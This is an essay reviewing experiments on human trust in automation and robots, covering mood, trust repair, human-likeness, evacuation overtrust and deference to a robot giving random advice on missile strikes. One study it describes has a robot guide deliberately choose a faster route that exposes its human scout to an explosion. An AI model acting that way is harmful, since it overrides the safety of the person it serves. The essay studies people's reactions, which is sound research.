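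Mood could affect decisions through liking. Gino and Schweitzer (2008) cite earlier studies in which good moods made people like others more and behave more generously. But people also like an aid because it has been right, so their liking can reflect some information about its performance, unlike a good mood from a comedy. Merritt suggested that designers could induce positive feelings to make users like an aid more. If this works equally well for accurate and inaccurate aids, it will improve calibration only among users who trust their aid too little, and it will make overtrust worse.

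A good mood would be more useful if it raised trust only in reliable machines. In some experiments on trust between people, good moods raised trust in partners who seemed trustworthy and lowered it in partners who did not. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* (Zieger, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports a driving-simulator experiment that varied both mood and reliability. Forty-eight students spent 12 minutes on a writing task designed to make them happy, angry or neutral. They then drove an automated car while a small humanoid robot beside them told them about events on the road. One robot was always right, and another got a third of its information wrong.

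Happy students with the reliable robot scored higher on part of an affective trust scale and took over the wheel more smoothly than students in other moods with the unreliable robot. Zieger and colleagues suggest that affective trust requires both happiness and high reliability. But these groups differed in both mood and robot, so we can't tell from this comparison whether happiness made the difference. Cognitive trust did not differ significantly. The experiment had only 16 students for each mood and included many questionnaires and driving measures. In 20 independent tests with no real effects, the chance of at least one significant result at the usual threshold is 64 percent.

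*The Effects of Emotions on Trust in Human-Computer Interaction* (2023) reviews 29 studies, and their results are also mixed. In many of them, trust was higher when people felt positive emotions or when the system responded with fitting empathy. Some found effects only for certain users or situations, and others found none. Emotional systems sometimes lowered trust because people perceived them as sarcastic or uncanny, but this is evidence about the emotion a machine expresses, not about its user's mood. Counting studies is also a poor way to judge how large an effect is. Journals tend to favour significant results, so the published record probably makes the effect of emotion look more dependable than it is.

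### Feelings that arise during the task

*Affective Process in Multi-User Interaction and Trust in Shared Technology* (Xu, 2016) tested whether feelings that arise during a task (integral emotions) are more closely connected with trust than feelings from an unrelated source (incidental emotions), such as Merritt's films, which had nothing to do with luggage screening. Teams of two worked on several computer tasks at once, using technology that was more reliable in some trials than in others. One person had the controls, and the other could only watch and give advice. Beforehand, both looked at pleasant, neutral or unpleasant pictures to produce an incidental emotion. Software then estimated their integral emotions from video recordings of their faces, and they rated their trust after the task.

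The pictures had no significant overall effect on trust, which agrees with Shirase. The emotions people showed on their faces during the task did predict trust, and they statistically accounted for some of the influence of the pictures and the working conditions. *Active and Passive User Trust in Sociotechnical Systems* (Montague, Lee and Xu, 2015), a report for the US Air Force that appears to cover the same experiment, adds that people who showed more positive emotion trusted the technology more, and that the effect of the pictures depended on how much positive emotion people showed during the task. Such an effect can disappear from the average if it is strong in some people and weak or reversed in others.

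Facial expressions don't reveal what caused them. In another of Xu's experiments, teammates influenced each other's expressions from moment to moment, so a smile that the software counted as integral emotion may have been a response to the other person. A correlation between smiling and trust therefore doesn't show that feelings about the machine produced the trust. This influence between teammates would also matter in a cockpit, where one pilot's unease about an autopilot could spread to a colleague who has seen nothing wrong.

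A later experiment, reported in *The Mediating Effects of Emotions on Trust through Risk Perception* (Avetisyan, Abolarin and colleagues, 2025), measured more specific feelings. Its 70 participants, mostly students and young adults, watched recordings of two real rides in self-driving cars. In one ride, the car could not get through a construction zone, and remote staff gave it incorrect guidance. In the other, it drove without errors. After each recording, they rated 19 emotion words and their trust in the car on seven-point scales. Trust was 1.85 points higher after the ride without errors. The researchers sorted the words into four groups and estimated how much of this difference each group could explain.

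| Group of emotions | Examples | Change when the car made no errors | Share of the effect on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Confident, secure, happy | +2.03 | 47% |
| Anxiety | Nervous, afraid | −1.37 | 18% |
| Hostility | Scornful, resentful | −1.64 | 11% |
| Loneliness | Lonely, isolated | −0.55 | Under 1%, not significant |

This method is called mediation analysis. The ride without errors lowered anxiety by 1.37 points, and each extra point of anxiety went with 0.24 points less trust among people who had watched the same ride. Multiplying the two gives 0.33 points of trust, or about 18 percent of the total. The shares in the table should not be added up, because Avetisyan and colleagues analysed each group of emotions separately and the groups overlap.

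The calculation describes a causal path only if anxiety lowers trust. The experimenters decided which ride people watched, but they did not decide how anxious each viewer would be. Suppose anxiety has no effect on trust at all. Each viewer forms an opinion of the car's competence, and every point of that opinion adds one point of trust and removes 0.74 points of anxiety. The ride without errors improves opinions by 1.85 points, so trust rises by 1.85 points and anxiety falls by 1.37. People who watch the same ride still differ in their opinions, and those who think less of the car are both more anxious and less trusting. If opinions have a variance of 0.5, and anxiety has a further variance of 1.27 for unrelated reasons, the slope between anxiety and trust is

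$$-\frac{0.74 \times 0.5}{0.74^2 \times 0.5 + 1.27} \approx -0.24$$

These invented numbers reproduce the published estimates for anxiety, and a researcher using this analysis would attribute 18 percent of the effect to anxiety, even though anxiety caused none of it. The example does not account for the same people having watched both rides, but doing so would not remove the problem.

Trust might also cause the emotions. Zieger and colleagues cite research by Dixon and others in which drivers whose trust in an automated vehicle rose were more likely to look happy, and drivers whose trust fell tended to look angry. Confidence has the largest share in the table, but feeling "confident" and "secure" about a car is almost the same as trusting it.

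The viewers were also not in the car, and they reported the emotions they expected to feel. Someone who says the ride would frighten her is partly judging how dangerous the car is, so her answer mixes the feeling with the belief that the experiment was meant to separate from it. To show that anxiety itself lowers trust, an experimenter would have to change people's anxiety without changing what they know about the car, for example by leading some of them through a calming exercise after the recording. The experiment also did not directly measure reliance, since viewers had no way to stop the car or take the wheel.

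The study does provide good evidence that what viewers saw the car do outweighed what others had told them, at least when its errors were obvious and came within minutes. Before the rides, one group learned that self-driving cars had more accidents per mile than human drivers, another learned about their safety benefits, and a third received no such information. These messages explained about 43 percent of the variation in trust at that stage, but no longer had a significant effect after the rides. Where failures are rare, what others say could influence trust for much longer.

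### Stress, time pressure and bodily signals

Acute stress is harder to study than a bad mood because someone under threat also has a racing heart and narrower attention, and may perform worse at the task itself. Avetisyan and colleagues cite a study by Kraus and others in which people who felt more anxious when introduced to an automated driving system trusted it less. These participants also tended to have lower self-esteem and more depressive traits, so their distrust might have come from a generally gloomy outlook rather than from their anxiety at that moment.

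Time pressure can increase reliance for reasons that have nothing to do with emotion. Suppose the drone operator is right 72 percent of the time when she can study the picture, and her program is right 68 percent of the time. When they disagree, her answer has a 55 percent chance of being right, so she should keep it. If six seconds is too short for a proper look and her accuracy drops to 60 percent, that chance falls to 41 percent, and the program is probably right. An observer who saw her defer more often under pressure might conclude that fear had made her dependent on the program, when she was only allowing for her own poorer judgement. An experiment can separate these explanations by also measuring people's accuracy under the same pressure without the machine.

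Mood may also affect reliance by changing how well people drive. Zieger and colleagues cite research by Jeon and others in which angry and happy drivers made more errors than fearful or neutral ones. An angry driver who knows she is driving badly has a reason to hand over control to the car, even if her anger hasn't changed her opinion of it.

*The Trust Project* (Rivers, Lohani and colleagues, 2016), an experiment for the US Air Force, studied how emotional support from a machine affects people's sense that they can cope with stress. Sixty-six people worked with a simulated robot. For some, the robot began with a social and emotional conversation meant to build a team, and for the rest it talked only about information. Each participant ranked equipment by its usefulness for surviving an emergency landing on the moon, and then analysed messages and satellite pictures to identify a suspected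 bomber. After hearing the robot's ranking, participants could change their own, and the researchers measured reliance by how far they moved their rankings towards the robot's.

After the social conversation, people who trusted the robot more also relied on it more (a standardised slope of .60), but after the conversation about information the slope was almost exactly zero. This suggests that an emotional relationship may affect whether people act on their trust, which could help explain why trust and reliance are so weakly correlated on average. The evidence is weak because the analysis included about 40 people and the difference between the two groups fell just short of significance (*p* = .06). The robot also produced its moon ranking by rearranging the participant's own, so moving towards it did not indicate good judgement.

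Participants who had the social conversation also rated their ability to cope with the task's demands higher, at 4.20 against 3.76. The task was doing puzzles, and Rivers and colleagues did not put anyone under acute stress. A friendly robot might also make a medic under fire feel more able to cope, or its conversation might distract the medic.

The self-driving experiment also measured viewers' heart rate and their skin's sweat response. Heart rate was higher on average during the ride with errors, but the sweat response did not differ significantly between the rides. Avetisyan and colleagues also compared, ten seconds at a time, viewers who had heard about accidents with viewers who had heard about safety benefits. They interpreted some rises in heart rate as breaches of trust, but a viewer's heart rate could equally rise because the traffic became more interesting. Overall, heart rate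 did not differ significantly between the groups given different information.

Zieger and colleagues describe an experiment by Waytz and others in which drivers went through an unavoidable simulated accident. Drivers whose car had a name, a gender and a voice stayed calmer, judging by their heart rate and by observers' ratings of how startled they looked, but they did not report significantly more trust. The researchers treated calmness as a form of trust, but a voice might soothe a driver without changing her opinion of the car.

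Montague and colleagues measured physiological compliance in teams, which is the degree to which two people's bodily signals rise and fall together. They found that it was related to how far teammates shared the same view of the technology. A monitor based on this measure might one day warn a commander that two crew members have begun to disagree about a machine. It could not show which of them was right, or whether trust they shared was justified.

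### What the participants had to lose

The emotions in all these experiments were much milder than those of people in mortal danger. Avetisyan and colleagues paid their participants 20 dollars to watch a car from a desk. No one would be shot if Drzakowski's students missed a gun, and no one in the moon exercise could run out of oxygen. A person saddened by a film also knows that the film is over, while a pilot chased by a missile grows more afraid until the danger passes.

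Stronger feelings might have different effects from milder ones, not just larger effects, which makes it harder to extrapolate. Mild anxiety could make an operator check a program more carefully, while terror could leave her unable to check it, so that she follows whatever it recommends. Shirase's null result therefore leaves open whether the drone operator's fear would change her decision in the courtyard, and Merritt's positive result gives little indication of how fear would change it. No ethics committee would let experimenters put volunteers in real danger to find out.

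## Experiments on machine errors, apologies and human-like behaviour

Trust can fall after a machine's error whether or not the user feels let down. Some experimenters have studied the role of feelings by keeping the consequences of a failure the same and changing the reason for it.

### Incompetent, selfish and dishonest partners

Alarcon (2021), in *Automation Biases in Human-Robot Trust Interactions*, reports on a US Air Force project that used a game called Checkmate. The participant plays a banker who lends real money to a runner. The runner earns money by collecting boxes in a virtual maze and then sends some of it back. Some participants believe the runner is another person and others believe it is a robot, but the experimenters recorded all the runner's moves in advance.

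The runner fails in the third and fourth of five rounds. A runner that lacks ability bumps into buildings and wanders to places with no boxes. One that lacks integrity collects as many boxes as before but returns less than it promised. One that lacks benevolence goes for red boxes, whose earnings it can't share with the banker. All three failures cost the banker half her loan. A failure of ability should damage performance trust, and the other two should damage moral trust.

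*Affective Responses to Trust Violations in a Human-Autonomy Teaming Context* (Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) compared people's feelings after a human or robot partner showed a lack of ability, benevolence or integrity. Positive feelings fell more with a robot when the partner lacked ability, but more with a human when it lacked benevolence or integrity. People had more negative feelings overall with a human partner, and failures of ability affected negative feelings more than failures of integrity did.

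The perfect automation schema predicts the result for ability, since people who expect a machine to be flawless are more disappointed when it fails. The results for benevolence and integrity fit the idea that only something with a will can betray people. But losing enthusiasm for a partner is different from becoming upset, so the robot's incompetence may have reduced people's enthusiasm more than a human's incompetence did without making them angrier.

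In a related experiment, reported in *Trust Violations in Human-Human and Human-Robot Interactions* (Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues, 2022), 44 people played Checkmate, a game in which they lent money to a human or to Nao, a small humanoid robot. The type of partner made no significant difference to how able, benevolent or honest people thought it was, although the researchers had expected people to punish an incompetent robot more than an incompetent human. Loans shrank from round to round, but after the failures people lent more to the robot than to the human.

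People may have lent less to the human because they were angrier with him, which would fit the stronger negative feelings that human partners provoked in the 2024 experiment. Testing this would require comparing each banker's feelings with the size of her next loan. There are also simpler explanations. The robot sat on the participant's desk, moving and talking, while the human was in another room. A robot also has no use for money, so it may not have looked greedy when it kept some.

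The experiment was also small, as Alarcon and colleagues acknowledge, with about seven people in each of the six combinations of partner and failure. Even a comparison of everyone paired with a robot against everyone paired with a human would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it was nearly 0.9 standard deviations or more. The lack of a difference in people's ratings is therefore weak evidence that they judge robots and humans alike.

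The wider Air Force project collected data from 204 people in person and 953 online, and its results also conflict.

| Experiment | What it measured | Robot compared with human after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Alarcon, Lyons and colleagues | Positive feelings | Fell more for ability, less for benevolence and integrity |
| Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues | Ratings of trustworthiness | No significant difference |
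| Alarcon, Hamdan and colleagues | Money lent | Stayed higher |
| Alarcon, in person | Ratings of trustworthiness | Fell more for ability and benevolence, same for integrity |
| Alarcon, in person | Money lent | No difference |
| Alarcon, online | Ratings of trustworthiness | Fell less overall, same for integrity |

The rows may not be independent, because the in-person experiments used the same game and may have shared some participants. Alarcon suggests that people judged humans and robots alike on integrity because the runner gave no reason for keeping the money, so people had nothing to apply their expectations about machines to. This explanation doesn't account for why the robot's ratings fell more than the human's in person but less online.

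In the experiments that compared lending, people never withdrew more money from a failing robot than from a failing human. If a robot's incompetence disappointed them more, this didn't visibly change how much they risked. But lending money in a game is not much like obeying a warning in a minefield, and a banker in the game has to lend to someone to earn anything.

### A mistake or a choice

Designers may make robots in the field put a mission ahead of one person's safety. Kox, Hennekens and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice*, studied this with 44 students, most of them Dutch. The students played scouts in a video game and followed a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a soldier for half of them and a four-legged robot, controlled by a hidden experimenter, for the other half.

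During each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone. In one mission, the guide then said that it had failed to advise the scout correctly because its sensor was too weak. In the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Both times it admitted that it had exposed the scout to danger. The students rated the guide from 1 to 5 before the explosion, after the explosion and after the explanation.

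| Explanation | Rating | Before | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

When a guide admitted an error, its ratings for benevolence and integrity recovered almost all they had lost, and its rating for ability recovered a little over a third. When it explained a deliberate choice, its ability rating partly recovered, its integrity rating did not recover significantly, and its benevolence rating fell further.

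The students had good reason to rate the guide's benevolence lower, since they had just learned that it would put speed ahead of their safety. Their ratings of its ability are harder to justify. A guide with a weak sensor will probably miss the next explosive too, but one that took a risk to save time may have a sensor that works perfectly. Ratings of ability should therefore have recovered much more after the choice than after the error, but they recovered by about the same amount.

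Kox and colleagues had also expected that admitting to a weak sensor would hold back the recovery of perceived ability. They suggest that the words "I failed to advise you correctly" worked as an apology. Some students also blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide was a robot and the sensor was part of it. If users in the field make the same distinction, they could keep following a robot that can't detect the danger because they think its judgement is sound.

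Every mission in the experiment included an explanation, so some of the recovery may have come from walking on for a few minutes without another explosion. But time passing would not explain why benevolence fell further after the choice.

Ratings were no different for the human guide than for the robot, possibly because both were game characters who could talk but not listen. Students gave the human guide only 2.7 out of 5 for human-likeness, compared with 2.2 for the robot, so the experiment was a weak test of whether people respond differently to a person and a machine.

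The experiment also couldn't measure reliance, because the students were told to stay close to the guide and could not disobey it. They liked the guide that had made a choice significantly less than the one that had made an error, but their stated willingness to take the same guide on another mission did not differ significantly.

### Apologies, explanations and regret

*Do You Still Trust Me?* (Esterwood and Robert, 2021) lists apologies, denials, explanations and promises as the ways people repair trust with one another. An apology expresses remorse, a denial rejects the blame, and an explanation gives the reason for what happened. The best strategy for a robot may depend on how it failed, but the evidence is contradictory. Kox and colleagues cite some studies in which apologies worked better after failures of ability and denials worked better after failures of integrity, and another that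 found the reverse.

Kox, Kerstholt and colleagues (2022) tested two parts of an apology, explanation and regret, separately and together in *Trust Repair in Human-Agent Teams*. Sixty-six people played a video game in which they returned to a base camp with a robot that watched for enemies. The robot reported no danger, but an enemy appeared. The robot then told everyone that its advice had been wrong. Some people also heard an explanation (the enemy had been carrying an ally's weapon), some heard that the robot was really sorry, some heard both, and some heard neither.

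Trust rose significantly only when the robot both gave an explanation and expressed regret (*p* < .001). Regret alone narrowly missed significance (*p* = .056), while the explanation alone (*p* = .142) and the bare admission (*p* = .199) were further from it. Kox and colleagues concluded that regret was crucial.

But the participants who would hear both regret and an explanation trusted the robot significantly less before the message than those who would hear only one. They had more trust to regain, and ratings that are unusually low by chance tend to rise when measured again. Each group also had only 14 to 18 people, too few to show that regret alone worked better than an explanation alone. The result is better evidence that a full apology helps restore trust than that regret is the part responsible.

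Another experiment, *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* (Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt, 2022), compared a full apology with silence. In it, 64 civilians watched first-person videos of two house searches, in which a small drone flew ahead and reported whether each floor was safe. The drone reported no danger on the second floor, but the viewer then ran into a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. For half the civilians, the drone then blamed a camera fault and said it was sorry to have put them in danger.

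Trust fell by 1.7 points on a six-point scale after the wrong report. It then rose by 0.80 points among people who heard the apology and by 0.34 among those who heard nothing. The apology therefore accounted for a little over half of the recovery. Kox and colleagues suggest that the rest came from moving on through the house without meeting another danger.

In one of the two houses, the drone also stated how certain it was, for example that a floor was clear "with 70% certainty". Civilians' trust in this drone fell less after the mistake. This can be explained without appealing to their feelings. A drone that is right 70% of the time is wrong in three of every ten reports, so one mistake is consistent with what it claimed. A mistake by a drone that reports the floor as clear without stating its certainty gives a stronger reason to doubt its next report.

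These experiments do not show how long a repair lasts. In all three studies by Kox and her colleagues, people gave their last rating within the same short mission or video, before they knew whether the machine's next advice was right. No participants returned the next day, and the machine made only one mistake in each mission. "Repair" in these experiments means a higher rating a few minutes after the message. A medic who works with the same monitor for years would also need evidence about the effect of repeated apologies.

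Lasting trust repair isn't always desirable. *Maintaining Human-AI Trust*, a dissertation (Kox, 2025), describes trust as a cycle of formation, violation and repair, and emphasises that the goal is calibrated trust. An apology can raise trust without improving the system's sensors. Suppose the drone operator's program is right 90 percent of the time, but after the fright with the boy she puts its accuracy at 70 percent. If an apology brings her estimate back to 90, it has corrected an error. But if the program is right only 70 percent of the time at dusk, the same apology makes her overtrust it.

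Explanations can be more useful because they can help a user predict when the robot will make another mistake. If she learns that it mistook an enemy for a friend because of the weapon he carried, she can check its reports more carefully wherever the enemy may have captured weapons, and trust it as before elsewhere. Her average trust might not rise, and a questionnaire that measures only her trust would then record a failed repair, even though she had learned to use the robot better.

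### Machines that look or behave like people

Apologies are one of many ways to make a machine seem more human. Alarcon describes experiments by de Visser and colleagues (2016), in which people guessed the next number in a sequence with advice from a computer, an animated character or a human. At first, people trusted the computer most and followed its advice most often. When the advice became less reliable, their trust in the computer fell faster than their trust in the character or the human. De Visser and colleagues called this slower loss of trust in human-like advisers "trust resilience".

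The advice in these experiments really had become worse, so people who quickly lost trust in the computer may have adjusted better than those who kept trusting the animated character. Resilient trust helps after a rare error by a good machine, because it stops the user from abandoning something useful, but it does harm if the machine has started to fail. The machine's appearance doesn't help the user tell which has happened.

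Other experiments that Alarcon reviews found effects on reported trust but none on behaviour. Xie and colleagues had people share drone missions with a partner they believed to be either a human or a robot, though the same software controlled both. Participants reported more trust in the supposed human but did not behave differently. In games about dividing money, Tulk and Wiese found that a robot's human-likeness had no direct effect on whether people accepted its offers, though people reported greater trust in the more human-like robots.

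In a 2026 study in *Science Robotics*, fifty people talked with a humanoid robot. When the robot was expressive, they processed its errors as social violations and trusted it less.

That result and de Visser's may both be right, because number sequences and conversations involve different kinds of error. A wrong number is a failure of ability, which people may forgive more readily in a human-like partner. In a conversation, a badly timed or irrelevant reply from an expressive partner can look like rudeness or a lack of interest. The 2024 Air Force experiment found that failures of goodwill and honesty hurt more when they came from a human. If expressiveness makes people judge a robot as they would a person, they could be more forgiving when it looks incompetent but harsher when it looks uncaring.

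An experiment could test this by varying how human-like a robot is and how it fails. By 2021, Alarcon had collected such data using the humanoid Nao, another robot with a few human features, and a plain mechanical arm, but had not yet analysed them. He expected the more human-like robots to lose less trust whatever the type of failure. If expressiveness has a drawback, they should lose less trust after failures of ability but more after failures of benevolence or integrity.

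In an emergency, the kind of error a machine makes may matter more than the average effect of giving it a friendly face. A rescue robot that misreads a map has made an error of ability. But if a robot chats warmly with a trapped person and then leaves to recharge without saying anything, that person may feel abandoned, even though the robot has done nothing wrong.

### Whether trained operators react in the same way

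Most of these experiments used students or other civilians. Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt repeated their house search with 65 members of the armed forces. The soldiers' trust fell by 1.5 points after the drone's mistake, close to the civilians' 1.7. It then recovered by 0.7 points on average, slightly more than the civilians' did. But the apology made no significant difference to the soldiers' trust, and a stated level of certainty did not significantly reduce the fall.

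In a later conversation, some of the soldiers said that people in the military often admit they were wrong but seldom say "I am sorry". Kox and colleagues suggest that the drone's wording broke the customs of the group it was supposed to belong to. If so, a plain admission might have worked better for soldiers than an expression of regret.

The apology may still work about as well for soldiers as for civilians, because a significant result in one group and a non-significant result in the other don't show that the groups differ. The apology's effect on trust recovery was about 2.3 times its standard error among civilians and 1.4 times among soldiers. If the effect was in the same direction in both groups, chance could easily produce a gap that size. The soldiers were also all men and nearly three years older on average, so the groups differed in more than military training.

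Experience might matter more when an operator supervises several machines. Researchers call it a pull-down effect when one unreliable machine lowers people's trust in the others working beside it. But in a study of fighter pilots who supervised several simulated drones, the pilots' trust in the other drones did not fall when one was unreliable. Training could explain this result, since pilots learn to identify which part of an aircraft has failed and keep using the rest. However, Lee and See reported the same pattern in simulated plants, so people may not need a pilot's training to limit their distrust to the unreliable machine.

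Whether the pilots were right depends on why the drone failed. Suppose four drones run the same software, and a pilot thinks there is a 90 percent chance that it is sound and gives wrong reports 2 percent of the time. She gives a 10 percent chance to a hidden defect that raises the error rate to 30 percent. Before any mistake, she should expect each drone to be wrong in 4.8 percent of its reports. After one drone makes an error, the probability of a defect rises to

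$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.3}{0.1 \times 0.3 + 0.9 \times 0.02} = 0.625$$

and she should expect errors in about 19.5 percent of the other drones' reports. In this case a pull-down effect is correct, and a pilot who keeps trusting the other three as before trusts them too much. If the error came from a cracked lens on one drone, it provides no evidence about the others, and she should go on expecting errors in 4.8 percent of their reports.

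## Simulated emergencies and simulated decisions to kill

Civilians who watched a drone miss an intruder said they trusted it less, but they had no chance to ignore its next report. Other researchers have staged emergencies in which people must follow or reject a machine's advice. In some, people followed machines they had good reason to doubt.

### A guide robot in a smoke-filled building

Robinette, Li and colleagues' *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016) describes the best-known experiment, in which a robot led 26 people to a conference room. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which had "Emergency Guide Robot" written on its side. It led 13 people straight to the room. With the other 13 it performed poorly, going into the wrong room and driving in a circle twice before it found the right one (Georgia Tech Research Institute, *In Emergencies Would You Trust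 a Robot?*, 2016).

The participants then shut the door, filled in a survey about robots and read a magazine article. Nobody had told them to expect an emergency. Meanwhile the researchers filled the hallway outside with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now lit with red lights and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which was marked with exit signs.

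All 26 followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it get lost a few minutes earlier. That is a small sample, but if only 80 percent of people would follow a robot after seeing it get lost, the chance that all 13 would do so is about 5 percent.

The researchers then tried harder to discourage people from following the robot, using 16 more volunteers. In some sessions the robot stopped moving and an experimenter said that it had broken down. In others, it directed people towards a dark room blocked by furniture during the emergency. R&D World quotes Robinette as saying that, of all 42 participants, 37 followed the robot, two waited beside it for instructions and three left by the marked exit. Since the original 26 all followed it, 11 of the 16 later volunteers must have followed it too. According to Georgia Tech, people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the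 emergency itself, so its behaviour then seems to have mattered more to them than its earlier performance.

Participants said afterwards that they trusted the robot. Wagner, one of the researchers, adds in the slides *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations* that they had concentrated on the robot and few had noticed the exit sign. The researchers suggested that the robot became an authority figure under time pressure. Wagner also thought people overestimate how much such machines know about the world.

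Following the robot may have been more sensible than it looks. The smoke was in the hallway the participants had come through, so going back that way could have seemed dangerous. A robot that can't find a conference room might still have a correct list of fire exits, just as a program might be good at finding vehicles but bad at recognising farmers. Participants who hadn't seen the exit sign also had no other guide. None of this justifies following the robot towards the blocked room, as some participants did.

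It is also unclear what fear contributed. In the abstract of a talk, University of Notre Dame's *Understanding Human-Robot Trust During Emergencies* (2024), Wagner suggested that fight-or-flight instincts may influence evacuees' decisions. But every participant faced the smoke and the alarm. To show that fear made them follow the robot, the experiment would have needed a comparison group who saw the same bad tour and then had to find their way out without an emergency.

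### Later evacuations, on screens and in buildings

People often gave up on a robot after one mistake in a computer simulation. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, had online workers find their way out of a virtual maze that looked like an office. Before each of two rounds, they chose whether to have a robot guide them. Some could earn a bonus for getting out quickly, and others had to escape within a time limit to survive. A good robot reached the exit in 30 seconds, while a bad one took 90 seconds or stopped in a corner with no exit in sight. Self-reported trust was 53 percent lower after bad guidance.

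Reported trust also matched behaviour far more closely here than in most research. The correlation between saying one trusted the robot and choosing to use it was .745, whereas Patton's average for trust and reliance was .15. However, the workers reported how much they had trusted the robot at the moment of choice only after they had chosen, and someone who has just turned the robot down would find it odd to say she trusted it.

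The maze and building experiments differ in more than the amount of fear. Workers in the maze could decline the robot before the round began, while people in the building had it in front of them. The maze robot offered to repeat the task it had just failed, while the one in the building switched from finding a room to pointing out an exit. People could also easily recognise a bad guide in the final version of the maze, because the researchers had dropped failures that participants had missed. In a pilot study, some people followed a robot for more than 15 minutes while it searched everywhere except where the exit was.

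Later evacuation studies show a similar split. *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) put people in an on-screen emergency where a crowd of animated figures went one way and the robot pointed another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it explained its directions. But according to *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023), people in simulations have often followed the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) tested people in a real building, setting off a smoke alarm without warning during an experiment with a robot. The robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit, and about 95 percent went with it. With 112 participants, compared with 26 in the original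 study, this is much stronger evidence that people will follow a robot to a less familiar exit. The study compared individuals with groups, and one approach to robot design with another, so it provides less evidence about whether people will follow a robot they have just seen fail.

Wagner helped run all of these experiments, so they should not be counted as independent confirmations. His own theory is that people decide whether to trust by weighing what they stand to lose. In *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* (2019), Wagner, Robinette and Howard acknowledge that some of their experiments support this theory and others conflict with it. If people weighed their potential losses, they should have been more careful with a bad guide in a burning building than in a maze on a screen.

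### Random advice about whom to kill

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, again including Wagner, gave people a task much like the drone operator's. The 135 students in Experiment 1 each made 12 decisions about whether to fire a missile.

In each trial, a student saw eight grey aerial pictures of buildings for 0.65 seconds each. Four were marked with a tick, which meant enemies, and four with a tilde, which meant civilian allies. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the student said which symbol it had carried and how confident she was. A human-like robot gave its opinion. The student answered and rated her confidence again, the robot commented on her answer, and she decided whether to fire.

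To get the students to take the task seriously, the experimenters showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage done by a drone strike. They also told the students that sparing an enemy would lead to civilian deaths, so no one could avoid doing harm by never firing. The robot introduced itself as able to process such images but fallible. It actually processed nothing and disagreed with the student in half of the trials, regardless of the right answer. Students did not find out during the task whether they or the robot had been right.

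When the robot agreed, students kept their answer 98.8 percent of the time. When it disagreed, they reversed 58.3 percent of their identifications, and in 61.9 percent of cases their decision about firing contradicted their first identification. Their first answers were right 72.1 percent of the time, but accuracy fell by about 18 points, to 53.8 percent, after the robot disagreed. The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so accuracy over the whole session fell by about 9 points.

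That fall could have been worse. If students had reversed their answers without any regard to whether they were right, they would have kept 41.7 percent of their correct answers and corrected 58.3 percent of their wrong ones. Their accuracy would then have been

$$0.721 \times 0.417 + 0.279 \times 0.583 \approx 0.46$$

The actual figure of 53.8 percent means that the robot's advice did not override everything the students knew. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, the students changed about 53 percent of their right answers and 72 percent of their wrong ones. They were more willing to change answers they had been unsure about, and these were more often wrong.

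Experiment 2 repeated the task online with 423 adults.

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Identifications reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Accuracy after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Accuracy if reversals were unrelated to correctness | 46% | 45% |

In Experiment 2, final accuracy was lower than it would have been if people had reversed their answers regardless of whether they were correct. Taken at face value, the percentages mean that people gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones. But Holbrook and colleagues also report a statistical model in which people were less likely to reverse correct first answers. These results can both be true only if first answers were right more than 75 percent of the time in the trials where the robot then disagreed, compared with 65 percent overall. That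 would be an unlikely coincidence, so the exact size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain, though the high rate of reversal is not.

Experiment 2 also tested whether a human-like appearance increased the robot's influence. When the robot disagreed with them, people who saw an animated humanoid with facial expressions and gestures reversed 67.9 percent of their identifications. The figure was 68.9 percent for people who saw a plain machine with cameras that talked in the same way, and 65.1 percent for those who saw the same machine give its verdicts only as text. Conversation made a small difference, and a human body made none that the experiment could detect. In Experiment 1, it made no difference whether the humanoid was in the room or projected on a screen. Because people deferred about two-thirds of the time even to the text-only machine, a friendly face can't be the main reason they deferred.

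### Whether the students trusted the robot too much

The robot's advice was worthless, so by definition any trust in it was overtrust. But someone who believes that an adviser is good should sometimes change her mind, and the benchmark formula gives the point at which she should. Suppose a participant is 55 percent sure of her answer and believes that the robot is right 70 percent of the time. When it disagrees, her confidence in her own answer should fall to

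$$\frac{0.55 \times 0.3}{0.55 \times 0.3 + 0.45 \times 0.7} \approx 0.34$$

She should reverse her identification. Average initial confidence in Experiment 1 was in fact about 55 out of 100, although the scale ran from "not at all" to "extremely", so the ratings were not probabilities. In Experiment 2, people rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 on a five-point scale and their own at 2.85. Anyone who believes the other party is better at a task should usually give way when they disagree.

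Someone who knew she was right 72 percent of the time should have kept her answer even when a robot she believed to be 70 percent accurate disagreed, because by the formula she would still be 52 percent sure. So some of the damage may have come from people underestimating their own accuracy, as well as overestimating the robot's.

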